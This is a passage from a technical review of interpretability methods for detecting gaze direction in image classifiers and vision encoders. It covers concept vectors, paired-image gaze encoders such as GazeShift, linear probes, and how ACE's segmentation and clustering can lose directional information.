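Lee and colleagues recommend borrowing from logic, where a concept such as "fox" is a statement about one thing and a relation such as "is part of" is a statement about two or more. Existing methods cover static attributes of objects (such as colour), whole scenes ("sunny") and images ("contrast"). Gaze direction is closest to the object attributes, but it is less local than colour and takes values on a circle.

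They also propose looking for temporal concepts, such as patterns of movement, and for concepts that combine several senses. An automated car, for example, has to distinguish a pedestrian from a picture of one on the side of a truck. Temporal information could help with gaze. If a fox turns its head in a video, its species, its fur and the drawing style stay the same, so a feature that changes steadily with the turn is a better candidate for gaze than one found by comparing different foxes. The feature could still represent only the head's direction, unless the eyes sometimes move separately in the video.

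Unlike gaze direction, ideas such as anger have no position or angle to measure. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* that networks recognise such ideas through concrete objects that conventionally stand for them, such as fire for "angry". They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract words that people find easy to picture. They then used transcoders to trace how CLIP and DINO models recognise the ideas. Transcoders are related to sparse autoencoders but approximate a layer's computation rather than its activations.

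Features for colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, followed by features for objects and then the abstract idea. The network processed icons that contained the written word differently, through features related to text. When Ding and colleagues intervened on the intermediate features, the results indicated that recognising the abstract ideas partly depended on them. This is evidence that a network can build an abstract concept out of visible things, at least for icons, which artists design to be understood in this way.

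Ordinary photographs contain no such stand-in for gaze direction. A beak can suggest a duck, but ducks have the same beak whether they look left or right. The arrows that Newen and colleagues added to their pictures are an exception, because arrows conventionally indicate direction. A network that learned to use them might have learned something closer to "fire means angry" than to how the head and eyes determine gaze direction.

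### Gaze in a conceptual space

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces can describe both gaze directions and the categories people form from them. In this theory, things have positions along quality dimensions, such as hue or size, and a concept is a region of the space these dimensions form. The regions are typically convex, which means that anything between two examples of a concept is also an example of it.

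Gaze direction would be a dimension in such a space, shaped like a circle for directions in the picture plane or a sphere if it includes depth. "Looking left" would be a region of it, such as all directions within 45 degrees of exact left. A discovery method could therefore succeed by finding the dimension and giving each animal a value, or by finding a few regions and reporting only whether a fox is looking left, right, up or down. The second result would be less precise but could still explain why a network chose the duck over the rabbit.

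This also means that clustering could in principle suit gaze. K-means clusters are convex regions too, but in the activation space, where position depends on everything else the network encodes as well as gaze. In the mixtures that Fel, Wang and colleagues propose for DINOv2, "left", "right", "up" and "down" could be four of the typical examples, with a head looking up and to the left falling between "up" and "left".

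## Methods that represent gaze direction as a variable

Researchers who build eye trackers give gaze its own variable rather than looking for it among clusters or atoms. In *GazeShift*, Shapira, Goldin and colleagues (2026) call gaze "an abstract, non-spatial attribute" that two or three angles can describe, and they reserve a separate part of their network for it.

Something has to link the variable to gaze direction. A researcher can supply measured directions, pairs of images that differ mainly in gaze, a generator that can edit gaze, or a model that already connects pictures with words like "left". A method is closer to automatic discovery when the researcher has to supply less.

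### Labels

TCAV uses two sets of pictures, one that shows a concept and one that doesn't. This suits a concept like stripes better than a continuous quantity like an angle. In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) replaced the two sets with a measurement for each picture. They wanted to explain a network that detects tumours in microscope images of breast lymph nodes, which pathologists judge partly by continuous quantities such as the size of the cell nuclei.

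Let $f_l(x_j)$ be the activation of picture $x_j$ at layer $l$, and let $c_j$ be the measured value. The regression concept vector is the $v$ that minimises

$$\sum_j \big(c_j - v \cdot f_l(x_j)\big)^2 .$$

It points in the direction in which the measurement increases. The sensitivity of the prediction is then the same directional derivative as in TCAV, with this $v$ in place of the old one. Where TCAV counts only how many derivatives are positive, Graziani and colleagues also use their size:

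$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma} .$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression accounts for, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities. A concept gets a low score if the network does not encode it well or if its effect varies a lot between pictures.

In their experiment, the contrast within the nuclei pushed the network towards "tumour", with a TCAV score of 0.75. The regression for the Euler coefficient, a measure of shape, was so unstable that the resulting vector was no better than a random one. TCAV's significance test still accepted the concept, but the test based on $Br$ rejected it.

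Graziani and colleagues did not test gaze, but a small change would extend their method to it. For a gaze angle $\theta_j$, an analyst would fit one vector $v$ to $\cos\theta_j$ and another vector $w$ to $\sin\theta_j$. Together, $v$ and $w$ span the two-dimensional subspace needed to represent gaze in the picture plane, and Ambivision has enough labels to fit them. The analyst would have to check the fit on pictures not used in the fitting, because an activation often contains more numbers than there are labelled pictures, and least squares can then match even meaningless labels.

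The summary score suits gaze less well. Suppose that turning to the left raises the "fox" score by 0.2 in half of the pictures and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half. The mean sensitivity is zero, so $Br$ is zero, and the TCAV score is 0.5, the value for a random vector, even though the network responds to direction in every picture. For the duck-rabbit, the sensitivity for that one picture would be more informative than any average.

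Researchers can also use labels to train a new model from the start. *Interpretable Concept-based Deep Learning Framework for Multimodal Human Behavior Modeling* (Li and Mahmoud, 2025) describes a model that estimates how engaged someone is in a conversation. It first predicts concepts such as facial muscle movements, head pose and gaze, and then computes engagement from them. On 20 test videos, its agreement with the annotated engagement (1 is perfect) was 0.59 from video alone and 0.80 with sound. The best model without concepts reached 0.83. In one example, the gaze concept fell from about 75 to 50 per cent as the person became distracted, and rose above 90 when she returned to the conversation.

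This concept records only whether the person looks straight ahead (1) or elsewhere (0), so it does not distinguish left from right. This is enough for judging engagement, but not for the duck-rabbit, where left and right matter. It also explains why Li and Mahmoud could safely mirror some of their training pictures, since mirroring would make a left-right label wrong unless they reversed it too. Their experiments removed parts of the architecture but not individual concepts, so it is unclear how much gaze contributed to the result.

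### Pairs of images

Gaze labels are hard to collect because somebody has to establish where a person was looking. Yu and Odobez's *Unsupervised Representation Learning for Gaze Estimation* (2019) presents itself as the first work to learn a gaze representation without such labels. It trains a network to turn one image of an eye into another. The network receives the first image and the difference between the two images' gaze representations, so those representations have to contain whatever changed between the images.

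*Cross-Encoder for Unsupervised Gaze Representation Learning* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) developed the idea further with an encoder that splits each image $I$ into a gaze feature $g$ and an eye feature $e$, which is meant to capture the eye's appearance. A decoder $D$ rebuilds the image from the two features. During training, the method swaps features between paired images.

One kind of pair shows the same eye at different times. The method swaps the eye features and penalises the error

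$$\lVert I_i - D(g_i, e_j) \rVert_1 + \lVert I_j - D(g_j, e_i) \rVert_1 .$$

If $e$ contained the gaze, the swap would spoil both reconstructions, so the gaze has to go into $g$. But the encoder could still put everything into $g$ and leave $e$ empty.

The other kind of pair prevents this. It shows a person's left and right eyes in the same frame, which point in nearly the same direction when she looks at something distant. Here the method swaps the gaze features:

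$$\lVert I_i - D(g_k, e_i) \rVert_1 + \lVert I_k - D(g_i, e_k) \rVert_1 .$$

Now $g$ must not contain what distinguishes one eye from the other. This is difficult because a left eye looks roughly like a mirrored right eye, but its gaze is not mirrored.

To test the features, Sun and colleagues trained a gaze estimator on them with 100 labelled images. On the UTMultiview dataset, without information about head pose, the average error was 17.2 degrees with features learned from only the first kind of pair and 8.8 degrees with features learned from both. An ordinary autoencoder, which rebuilds each image from its own features, had an error of 18.5 degrees. Adding the second kind of pair made much less difference on two other datasets, where the error fell from 8.5 to 7.3 degrees and from 8.1 to 7.6 degrees.

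The separation is also incomplete. Both eyes in a frame belong to the same person under the same light, so nothing in the training forces $g$ to exclude identity or lighting. Sun and colleagues did find a few clusters of gaze features that belonged to individual people.

### The two encoders of GazeShift

GazeShift uses only pairs of the same eye, but it gives gaze and appearance an encoder each. For a source frame $x_s$ and a target frame $x_t$, it computes

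$$A_s = f_{\text{app}}(x_s), \qquad g_t = f_{\text{gaze}}(x_t) .$$

The source's appearance $A_s$ is a grid that preserves the layout of the eye, while the target's gaze $g_t$ is a single vector without spatial positions. The network has to reconstruct the target frame from the two.

Self-attention first mixes information between the positions of the grid, giving $A'_s$. The gaze vector then determines a weighted average $c$ of values computed from $A'_s$, and the network adds $c$ to every position. A decoder turns the result into an image. The target frame influences the reconstruction only through $g_t$, and $g_t$ acts only through an average of the source's own features, so few details of the target's appearance can reach the reconstruction.

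Training compares the reconstruction $\hat x_t$ with the real target, but not equally at every pixel $i$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_i w_i^{\gamma}\,(x_{t,i} - \hat x_{t,i})^2}{\sum_i w_i^{\gamma}} .$$

The weights $w_i$ come from the network's attention and are largest around the iris. The exponent $\gamma$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates there, and $\gamma = 1$ worked best.

Shapira and colleagues trained GazeShift on infrared images from cameras inside a virtual-reality headset. Their dataset, VRGaze, has 2.1 million images of 68 people, seven of whom they kept for testing. The training uses no gaze labels, but the model outputs a vector that does not directly give gaze angles. A regression fitted to a few labelled images converts the vector to angles.

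| Method | Labels used | Average error on VRGaze |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | Throughout training | 1.54° |
| Variational autoencoder | 17 to 60 per test person | 5.30° |
| Cross-Encoder | 17 to 60 per test person | 2.15° |
| GazeShift | 17 to 60 per test person | 1.84° |
| GazeShift | 200 shared by all test people | 2.13° |

The variational autoencoder reconstructs images individually, and its error is more than twice that of either method that uses pairs. Adding the separate encoders to a simpler version reduced the error only from 2.15 to 2.10 degrees. The attention step then reduced it to 2.07, and the weighted loss to 1.84. Most of the improvement thus came from concentrating on the right region of the image, even though gaze direction itself has no location.

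Shapira and colleagues also checked whether the two encoders had divided the information as intended. Changing only the lighting and contrast of an eye image changed the gaze vector by an average cosine distance of 0.08, compared with 0.17 for different gaze directions under similar lighting. Gaze has the larger effect, but 0.08 is not negligible, and the check did not cover differences between people. The variable does change continuously, since moving gradually from one gaze vector to another made the generated eye move smoothly.

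A headset camera moves with the head, so on VRGaze the variable is the angle of the eye relative to the head. Ambivision's labels, by contrast, give only the direction of the head. On MPIIGaze, a set of webcam-style images of people at a laptop, GazeShift's error was 7.15 degrees. The head and lighting also vary in these images, so Shapira and colleagues chose pairs from short stretches of the same video to keep changes other than gaze small.

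Bao and Lu (2024), in *Unsupervised Gaze Representation Learning from Multi-view Face Images*, report that representations learned from eye images degrade severely at large head angles, and they use whole-face images from several cameras instead. *Contrastive Representation Learning for Gaze Estimation* (2022) also uses several cameras. In its method, the gaze variable should stay the same when a picture's appearance is altered in selected ways, and change predictably when the viewpoint changes. If $R$ is the rotation from one camera's coordinates to another's, a gaze vector $u$ in the first becomes $Ru$ in the second.

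All these results concern human eyes and faces. For animals, a video of a fox turning its head in front of a fixed camera could supply the pairs. Yu and Odobez report promising results for human head pose with their method, which suggests that the approach is not restricted to eyes. Even with an error of 7 degrees, a method would distinguish left from right in most pictures.

### Why unpaired images are not enough

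Sun and colleagues cite a theoretical reason for using such constraints. Locatello and colleagues showed in 2019 that a method cannot separate the factors behind a set of unlabelled images without an *inductive bias*, which is an assumption built into the model or made about the data.

A simple case illustrates the problem. Suppose that two independent, normally distributed numbers determine every image, $g$ for gaze and $e$ for appearance, both with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

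$$u = \frac{g+e}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{g-e}{\sqrt 2} .$$

Like $g$ and $e$, $u$ and $v$ are independent and normally distributed, with the same mean and variance. Since $g$ and $e$ can be recovered from them, a generator that starts from $u$ and $v$ can produce the same images with the same frequencies, even though $u$ and $v$ each mix gaze with appearance. A method therefore could not determine which description is right from single images, however many it had.

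Pairs of images provide the missing information. If two images share $e$ but differ in $g$, both $u$ and $v$ change between them, so neither can be the appearance variable. Such pairs, which are the Cross-Encoder's first kind, still permit a false gaze variable like $g+e$. Pairs that share $g$ but differ in $e$ rule it out. Even then, $-g$ would also satisfy every constraint, so the pairs cannot establish which end of the scale corresponds to looking left. This is one reason the methods still need a few labels at the end.

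The impossibility result does not rule out automatic discovery in general, because assumptions other than pairing can also make it possible. In *When Are Post-Hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2023), Leemann and colleagues proved that classical methods related to PCA can recover the true concepts if the concepts vary independently and do not follow normal distributions. Gaze may well fail the first condition. For example, if animals on the right of a photograph tend to look left, gaze and position are not independent, and a method that assumes they are may return a mixture of the two.

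Whether paired training counts as discovery is debatable. The training images are unlabeled, but a researcher who wants a gaze variable selects pairs that differ mainly in gaze, and so effectively names the concept beforehand. Pairs taken from ordinary video, without regard to what changes in them, would be closer to discovery. The resulting variable would represent whatever changed most often, which could be gaze, the animal's position or the light.

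### Edited images

Another approach edits pictures and measures how the classifier's output changes. StylEx (2021) leaves a trained classifier unchanged and trains an image generator that takes the classifier's output into account. It then varies the generator's internal settings one at a time to find those that change this output most. A person looks at the edited pictures and names what changed. Later methods work similarly but use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

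If $x$ is a picture, $x'$ an edited version and $s_k$ the score for class $k$, the effect of the edit is

$$\Delta_k = s_k(x') - s_k(x) .$$

No one has to supply labels or choose pairs, and an edit doesn't have to correspond to a segment. A single edit could turn a fox's head, changing the eyes, ears and muzzle together. But the generator would need a setting that turns only the head, and Locatello's result applies here too, so such a setting is not guaranteed to exist. If turning the head also made the fur darker, a change in the score would be hard to interpret.

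Gaze-redirection networks already make part of the edit that such a test requires. GazeShift can combine the appearance of one eye image with the gaze of another, and an experimenter could run a classifier on the resulting images. Shapira and colleagues built GazeShift for eye tracking, so they did not test how a classifier would respond to these images.

How a method displays its edits also matters. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) uses concept vectors to generate exaggerated versions of chest X-rays, then maps the absolute difference between the edited and original images, $|x' - x|$. The map can show where a medical finding would appear. But for gaze, it would be the same whether a fox was turned from left to right or back again, because swapping $x$ and $x'$ does not change the absolute difference. A reader would need to see both pictures,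 in order, to tell which way the fox was turned.

### Vision-language models

The remaining option is to use a model whose vocabulary already includes directions. An analyst could give a vision-language model, which takes images and text, the pictures on which an atom is most active and similar pictures on which it is not, and ask how the two sets differ. If the model can detect gaze direction reliably, it might suggest "looking left" when a person might overlook that every fox faces left.

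Two papers give reasons to doubt this. *VL4Gaze* (2025) argued that nobody had systematically examined whether such models could interpret gaze, and introduced a benchmark to do so. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment that asked models and people what a person in a photograph was looking at. They varied whether the person's head pointed at that object, at a different object or in no prescribed direction. The models did substantially worse than people. Zhang and colleagues ruled out low resolution and difficulty in naming the objects as explanations, and concluded that the models relied on the head instead of the eyes.

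This bias may matter less for animals, whose eyes often reveal little about where they are looking. It also seems correctable. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a vision model in a small experiment, and they attribute the bias to the training data rather than the architecture.

More recent results show a large gap between general models and a specialised one. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) present GazeAnywhere in *Gaze Target Estimation Anywhere with Concepts*. It takes a picture and a description of a person, such as "the boy in the red shirt", and marks where that person is looking. They trained it on about 120,000 examples. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and correct locations on two test sets, as a fraction of the image's dimensions.

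| Model | GazeFollow-Concept | VAT-Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.201 | 0.286 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.216 | 0.292 |
| GazeAnywhere, person not specified | 0.144 | 0.210 |
| GazeAnywhere, location of the person's head given | 0.100 | 0.131 |
| GazeAnywhere, full description of the person | 0.099 | 0.123 |

The two general models had no training for this test, and neither was among the strongest available in 2026, so their errors do not show the limit of what such models can do. Some of the error might also come from having to give a location as coordinates.

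The middle row shows that GazeAnywhere made smaller errors than the general models even when it was not told whose gaze to follow. A network can evidently predict many of the targets from the scene, perhaps because one object is conspicuous or several people are looking at it. Naming the right object is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that a network uses gaze direction, unless the experimenter varies the gaze while keeping the scene the same, as Zhang and colleagues did with the head.

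The descriptions could also have revealed the answer, since they include the person's pose and which way she is facing. This seems to have had little effect, because GazeAnywhere performed nearly as well when it received only the location of the head.

The "concept" in the title of the work by Cao and colleagues is the description of the person, and the output is a place. A direction follows by subtraction. If $p_h$ is the centre of the head and $p_t$ the target, the direction in the picture plane is

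$$d = \frac{p_t - p_h}{\lVert p_t - p_h \rVert} .$$

GazeAnywhere predicts both points, so it could supply $d$ for a person looking at something in the picture. When the target is outside the frame, it outputs only that fact, which would be a serious limitation for the duck-rabbit and most portraits of animals, where there is nothing in the picture to look at.

Cao and colleagues also had Gemini count how often a person's gaze shifted in ten videos recorded with augmented-reality glasses, with and without GazeAnywhere as a tool. The tool reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's error from 9.2 shifts per minute to 2.3, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6.1 to 2.5. The same combination might work for naming concepts, with a specialised network measuring gaze and a language model describing the pattern.

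### From a separate network to the classifier

Most of these methods face the same objection as the segmenters, though to varying degrees. The classifier that needs explaining is a different network and may not represent gaze at all.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | Where the gaze variable is |
|---|---|---|
| Regression concept vectors | A measured direction for every picture | In the classifier's activations |
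| Li and Mahmoud's engagement model | Gaze labels during training | In a new model |
| Cross-Encoder and GazeShift | Suitable pairs, and some labels for calibration | In a separate encoder |
| Edited images | A generator that can change gaze alone | In the generator, with a test of the classifier's output |
| Vision-language model | Groups of pictures to compare | In the model's description |

Only regression concept vectors look for a gaze variable inside the classifier. Edited images test the classifier directly, but a response to an edit does not prove that the classifier has a gaze variable, because turning a head also changes which parts of it are visible. A lack of response does not prove that the variable is absent, since a network can encode gaze at some layer without using it to compute the class score.

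GazeAnywhere is an intermediate case. Its image encoder is DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. Cao and colleagues kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained only the layers that process its output. The information needed to locate a gaze target must therefore be present in features that were not adapted to gaze. However, the trained layers include a transformer, which can itself combine information about the head, the eyes and the scene. DINOv3 may provide only that information, with the later layers calculating gaze from it.

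A separate gaze encoder can still help to explain a classifier. An analyst could run the encoder on thousands of unlabelled pictures and use its output as the measurements for a regression concept vector in the classifier. This would replace most of the hand-made labels, but the encoder's errors would carry over. If it estimated gaze from the head alone, a good fit would show only that the classifier encodes head direction. A poor fit would also be informative if the encoder was accurate on those pictures, because the gaze information would then have been in the images. The analyst could ask whether the classifier had lost that information or encoded it in a form that a linear regression cannot read.

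## Where gaze direction is lost: the model, the segments or the clustering

A discovery method may return no gaze concept because the classifier doesn't use gaze. Newen and colleagues attribute ACE's result to its segments, but gaze direction could equally have been missing from the network's activations, or present there and lost when ACE clustered them.

### Encoded, used and discovered

A layer *encodes* gaze direction if a simple function can predict the direction from the layer's activations, including on pictures not used to fit the function. The network *uses* gaze for a class if changing only the encoded direction changes the class score. A method has *discovered* gaze if a concept it returns, or a small set of them, tracks the direction an animal faces, whatever the species.

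The function has to be simple because a photograph's pixels already determine the gaze direction, so a powerful enough program could read it from the pixels or from any layer that preserves them. Researchers usually choose a linear probe, a linear model trained to read a known property from activations. If the probe succeeds, the network has put the property into an accessible form. If it fails, the property may still be there in a form that a linear model can't read.

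A network can encode a property such as gaze direction without using it. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports an example in which a linear probe on the activations of a small vision-language model estimated how far each finger of a hand was bent, with an average error of 7.3 degrees. The model's own written answers had an error of 20.0 degrees with the best prompt. Brief fine-tuning on 2,000 images reduced that error to 7.5 degrees, which suggests that the network had already encoded most of the information but had not used it in its answers.

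### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

The most direct evidence that an ordinary classifier separates left from right concerns dogs and comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). Olah and colleagues examined the weights connecting individual units in InceptionV1 and worked out what the units compute. InceptionV1 is an ImageNet classifier and a predecessor of the network that Ghorbani and colleagues explained with ACE.

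Over three layers, they found two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for those facing right. Units in each pathway inhibit those in the other, so evidence for a left-facing head weakens the response to a right-facing one. The pathways then feed into units that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The arrangement of parts also matters within the pathways. For example, a unit for a head with a neck responds only if the head is on the correct side of the neck.

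This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have recognised dog heads from a jumble of eyes, fur and snout without distinguishing left from right. It was trained without labels for direction, and apparently learned the distinction because this helped it classify dogs.

The circuit also shows why the choice of layer matters. A discovery method applied to the layer where the pathways meet could return "dog head" and correctly find no direction in it, even though the previous layer represented direction. ACE used a late layer of Inception-V3. It is not known whether that network contains a similar circuit, because Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that different networks learn the same features, and that evidence was about simpler features such as curves.

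The units respond only to dogs, and to the direction of the head rather than the eyes. Olah and colleagues also noted that other connections bypass the two pathways, and they left testing their account by editing the weights for a later article. The evidence that the network encodes head direction is therefore stronger than the evidence that it uses this information. They tested curve detectors more thoroughly by rotating a picture and watching the response pass from one detector to the next. A similar test for gaze could gradually turn a computer model of a dog's head from left to right.

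### Probes on frozen encoders

Shkolnikov looked for gaze direction in frozen encoders (trained networks whose weights are kept fixed) by averaging each encoder's activations over all locations in a face photograph and fitting a linear probe to the averages. On 45,000 photographs, the probe explained 79 per cent of the variation in gaze for DINOv3, with an average error of 3.1 degrees. It explained 58 per cent for DINOv2, 56 for CLIP and 48 for ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt-L is the closest of these to the classifiers that ACE explains, so those classifiers probably encode some gaze information too, though in a less accessible form than DINOv3.

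These figures may be too high for new faces. The photographs show only 15 people, and Shkolnikov split the photographs at random, so the same people appear in the fitting and test sets. An experiment on head pose avoided this problem by reserving four of 20 people for the test. With DINOv2's activations averaged over the whole picture, the probe accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in left-right head angle. This rose to 96 per cent when Shkolnikov replaced the plain average with one that learned which locations to emphasise, though he used the test pictures to decide when to stop training this version, so the second figure is somewhat inflated. The face fills only part of these pictures, and a plain average dilutes it with background. Averaging over all locations can therefore hide head direction that the network encodes well at some of them.

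In *Gaze-LLE*, Ryan, Bati and colleagues (2024) predicted gaze targets, the places where people in a picture are looking. Earlier systems had a separate network for an enlarged view of the person's head. Ryan and colleagues suspected that this network was unnecessary because DINOv2 already captured gaze direction. They froze DINOv2, trained a small decoder on its output, and compared versions with and without the head view. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the decoder scored 0.954 with the head view and 0.953 without it. A purely convolutional decoder, which combines information only over short distances, scored 0.932 with the head view and 0.916 without it.

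The result supports their suspicion but does not prove it, because the better decoder contains a transformer layer and, as with GazeAnywhere, may itself have computed the direction from the head and eyes. Ryan and colleagues also found that much depends on the decoder. When they replaced the original encoder in three older gaze systems with a frozen DINOv2, all three got worse, and one system's score fell from 0.921 to 0.875. Tests on those systems alone might have suggested that DINOv2 was poor at gaze.

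They then compared encoders using their own decoder. The average distance between predicted and annotated targets was 0.151 of the image size with an encoder trained on ImageNet's class labels, 0.126 with one trained on ImageNet to fill in hidden parts of pictures, and 0.099 with DINOv2, which learned from many more pictures. The first two encoders learned from the same collection, so the number of pictures can't explain the difference between them. Learning to name objects seems to preserve less of the information needed to predict gaze targets, which is plausible because an animal's label doesn't depend on where it is looking.

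### What a successful probe may be reading

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the direction. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, showed this for the direction from which a camera views a scene. Ding rendered scenes with a red and a blue sphere and moved the camera around them while keeping the centres of the spheres at the same pixels, so that perspective, shading and shadows changed but the layout did not.

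Linear probes on eight frozen models recovered the viewing direction in new scenes to within about 7 degrees, but a small network given only measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows did just as well. Their accuracy differed only when the camera moved well outside the positions used for fitting. The small network's error then rose to 63 degrees, while the probes' error stayed between 6 and 9 degrees for seven models and rose to 22 for the eighth. Accuracy on familiar camera positions was therefore weak evidence of how the models encoded direction.

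A gaze probe needs a similar comparison. It might rely on the outline of a fox's muzzle, and could then fail on an owl. An experimenter could fit the probe to some species and test it on others, and do the same with a program that receives only measurements of the outline.

The test might also show that no shared direction exists. In Ding's scenes with spheres, one two-dimensional plane in the activations represented viewing direction for every scene. With scanned household objects, each pair of objects had its own plane, and no model had one that worked for all pairs. A classifier could likewise encode left and right separately for foxes and for ducks, in which case there would be no single "looking left" concept for a discovery method to find.

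### Pictures made of scattered segments

The ACE paper gives evidence that a classifier may be able to recognise images without using gaze. Ghorbani and colleagues made 100 pictures per class by placing segments from the class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image. Inception-V3 classified more than 80 per cent of these pictures correctly for 20 classes, including zebra and liner, and over 40 per cent for more than half of the classes. Guessing among 1,000 classes would be correct 0.1 per cent of the time.

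If scattered patches of zebra skin are enough for the classifier to answer "zebra", it doesn't need the arrangement of the animal's parts to give that answer. Gaze direction depends on arrangement, so the classifier doesn't need that either. We would expect this if ACE found no gaze concept because gaze direction was of little use for classification.

The test is limited because scattering the segments does not change the arrangement inside each one, and a large segment may contain a whole head that still faces one way. Also, even if the network can classify images without the arrangement of the segments, it may still use that arrangement when it is available. In the classes with lower scores, arrangement may have mattered more, or the network may have handled the unusual pictures poorly.

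The result is compatible with the dog circuit. A network can separate left-facing from right-facing heads to recognise both, and then give a photograph and its mirror image the same class score. Direction would be part of the computation without making any class more likely. ACE's importance score measures a concept's effect on one class, so it should give "looking left" no importance in such a network. The duck-rabbit differs because its two directions go with different animals.

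### What isolation removes

Suppose that a classifier does encode gaze in intact photographs. An isolated eye segment no longer shows on which side the muzzle lies, and many animals have dark, round eyes that look almost the same in a mirror. Let $x$ be a photograph of a fox looking left, $x'$ its mirror image, and $s(x)$ and $s(x')$ the two eye segments. If the segments are identical, then

$$f_l(s(x)) = f_l(s(x'))$$

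at every layer $l$. No clustering method, dictionary or probe can then tell the directions apart, however well the network handles the full photographs.

Real eye segments usually include some fur and are not perfectly symmetrical, so gaze direction is only partly lost, as it was for the people who saw just the eyes in the experiment by Langton and colleagues.

The change in proportions when ACE resizes a segment can also alter an angle. If the width grows by a factor $p$ and the height by a factor $q$, a muzzle at an angle $\theta$ to the horizontal ends up at $\theta'$, where

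$$\tan\theta' = \frac{q}{p}\tan\theta .$$

If a segment is twice as wide as it is high, stretching it to a square gives $q/p = 2$. A muzzle that pointed 30 degrees upwards then points 49 degrees upwards. The stretch therefore preserves whether the muzzle points left or right, but not its precise angle.

Changing a segment's scale preserves the gaze direction but may stop the network from recognising the part. If an eye 30 pixels wide is enlarged to fill an input 300 pixels wide, units that respond to eyes in ordinary photographs may not respond to it. Losing the segment's original position matters more for relations than for gaze direction.

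Most of these losses affect small segments. ACE's coarsest setting divides a picture into only 15 segments, so one may contain a whole head, including the eye, ears and muzzle. If ACE fails to separate such segments by direction, it is less likely to be because they were cut out of the picture. ICE and MCD avoid the problem altogether because they take their vectors from intact images.

A method that treats each location separately may miss gaze direction even when the image is intact. In PixArt-α, an image generator and one of Ding's eight models, the plane for viewing direction accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the *difference* between the activations of the two spheres. A plane fitted to either sphere alone accounted for only 5 per cent. If a classifier encoded gaze in the difference between its activations at the eye and at the muzzle, clustering one location at a time would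 capture little of it.

### Two illustrations of clustering

Clustering can lose a direction that the activations contain in full. The two examples that follow are illustrations with invented numbers, not measurements.

Imagine that a network's activations for animal heads have only two coordinates. The horizontal coordinate is 3 for a fox and −3 for a duck. The vertical coordinate is 1 for an animal looking left and −1 for one looking right. With equal numbers of each kind of picture, the activations form four equal groups at $(\pm 3, \pm 1)$.

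K-means with two clusters could divide them by species or by gaze. Dividing by species puts the centres at $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$, so every activation is 1 away from its centre. Dividing by gaze puts them at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, so every activation is 3 away. The mean squared errors are

$$1^2 = 1 \quad \text{for species}, \qquad 3^2 = 9 \quad \text{for gaze},$$

and the best division is by species. With a third cluster, k-means would split one of the species by gaze, leaving an error of 0.5. With four, the error is zero and the clusters are "fox looking left", "fox looking right", "duck looking left" and "duck looking right". None of them is "looking left".

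A linear probe can still read gaze without error, because the vertical coordinate alone determines it. PCA would also find this coordinate, as a component with a tenth of the total variance. ACE doesn't compare its clusters with each other, but someone who had only the four clusters could recover the gaze direction by subtracting the centre of the right-looking cluster from that of the left-looking one for each animal, since the difference is $(0, 2)$ for both foxes and ducks.

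K-means would have divided the activations by gaze first if gaze had made the larger difference. In a real network, fur colour, background, lighting and many other factors also change the activations. Five independent two-way differences produce $2^5 = 32$ groups, more than the 25 clusters that ACE forms. If all five were larger than the difference made by gaze, k-means would probably never separate left gaze from right gaze.

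Dictionaries let "fox" and "looking left" be active together, but they don't guarantee a separate atom for each. Take ten species and two directions, and represent every species $i$ by a vector $s_i$ and every direction $j$ by a vector $g_j$, all of length one and perpendicular to one another. The activation for an animal is the sum

$$a_{ij} = s_i + g_j .$$

The table compares two dictionaries that both reconstruct all 20 possible activations exactly, with atoms of length one.

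| | Shared atoms | Combined atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms in the dictionary | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Active atoms per image | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of the codes per image | 2 | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ |
| Atom for "looking left" | Yes | No |

The combined version does not fit in a dictionary of only 12 atoms, and the shared version cannot reconstruct anything if only one atom may be active at a time. When there is room for both, the usual penalty on the sum of the codes favours the combined atoms, because their sum is 1.41 rather than 2. A larger dictionary can therefore make gaze harder to find in the same activations.

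The rule that stabilised the DINOv2 dictionary has a stronger effect in this example, where it rules out an atom for "looking left" with no species in it. Fel, Wang and colleagues required every atom to be a weighted average of real activations. Here, every activation contains one unit of species and one unit of direction, so every weighted average does too. The closest permitted atom is the average of all left-looking animals, which contains a little of each species, and exact reconstruction requires a separate atom for each of the 20 combinations. Real activations are less regular and the DINOv2 dictionary only approximates them, so the rule does not necessarily exclude a gaze atom there, but it could favour atoms such as "fox looking left".

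An analyst who groups atoms by similarity could also miss the connection between separate atoms for left and right. Fel, Wang and colleagues warn that such an analysis may treat atoms pointing in opposite directions as unrelated, when they are two ends of one scale.

### Finding the stage at which accuracy falls

All these failures would look the same in ACE's output. An experimenter could tell them apart by fitting the same kind of gaze probe to activations from whole photographs, head crops and isolated eye segments, then checking whether clusters of those activations separate gaze directions.

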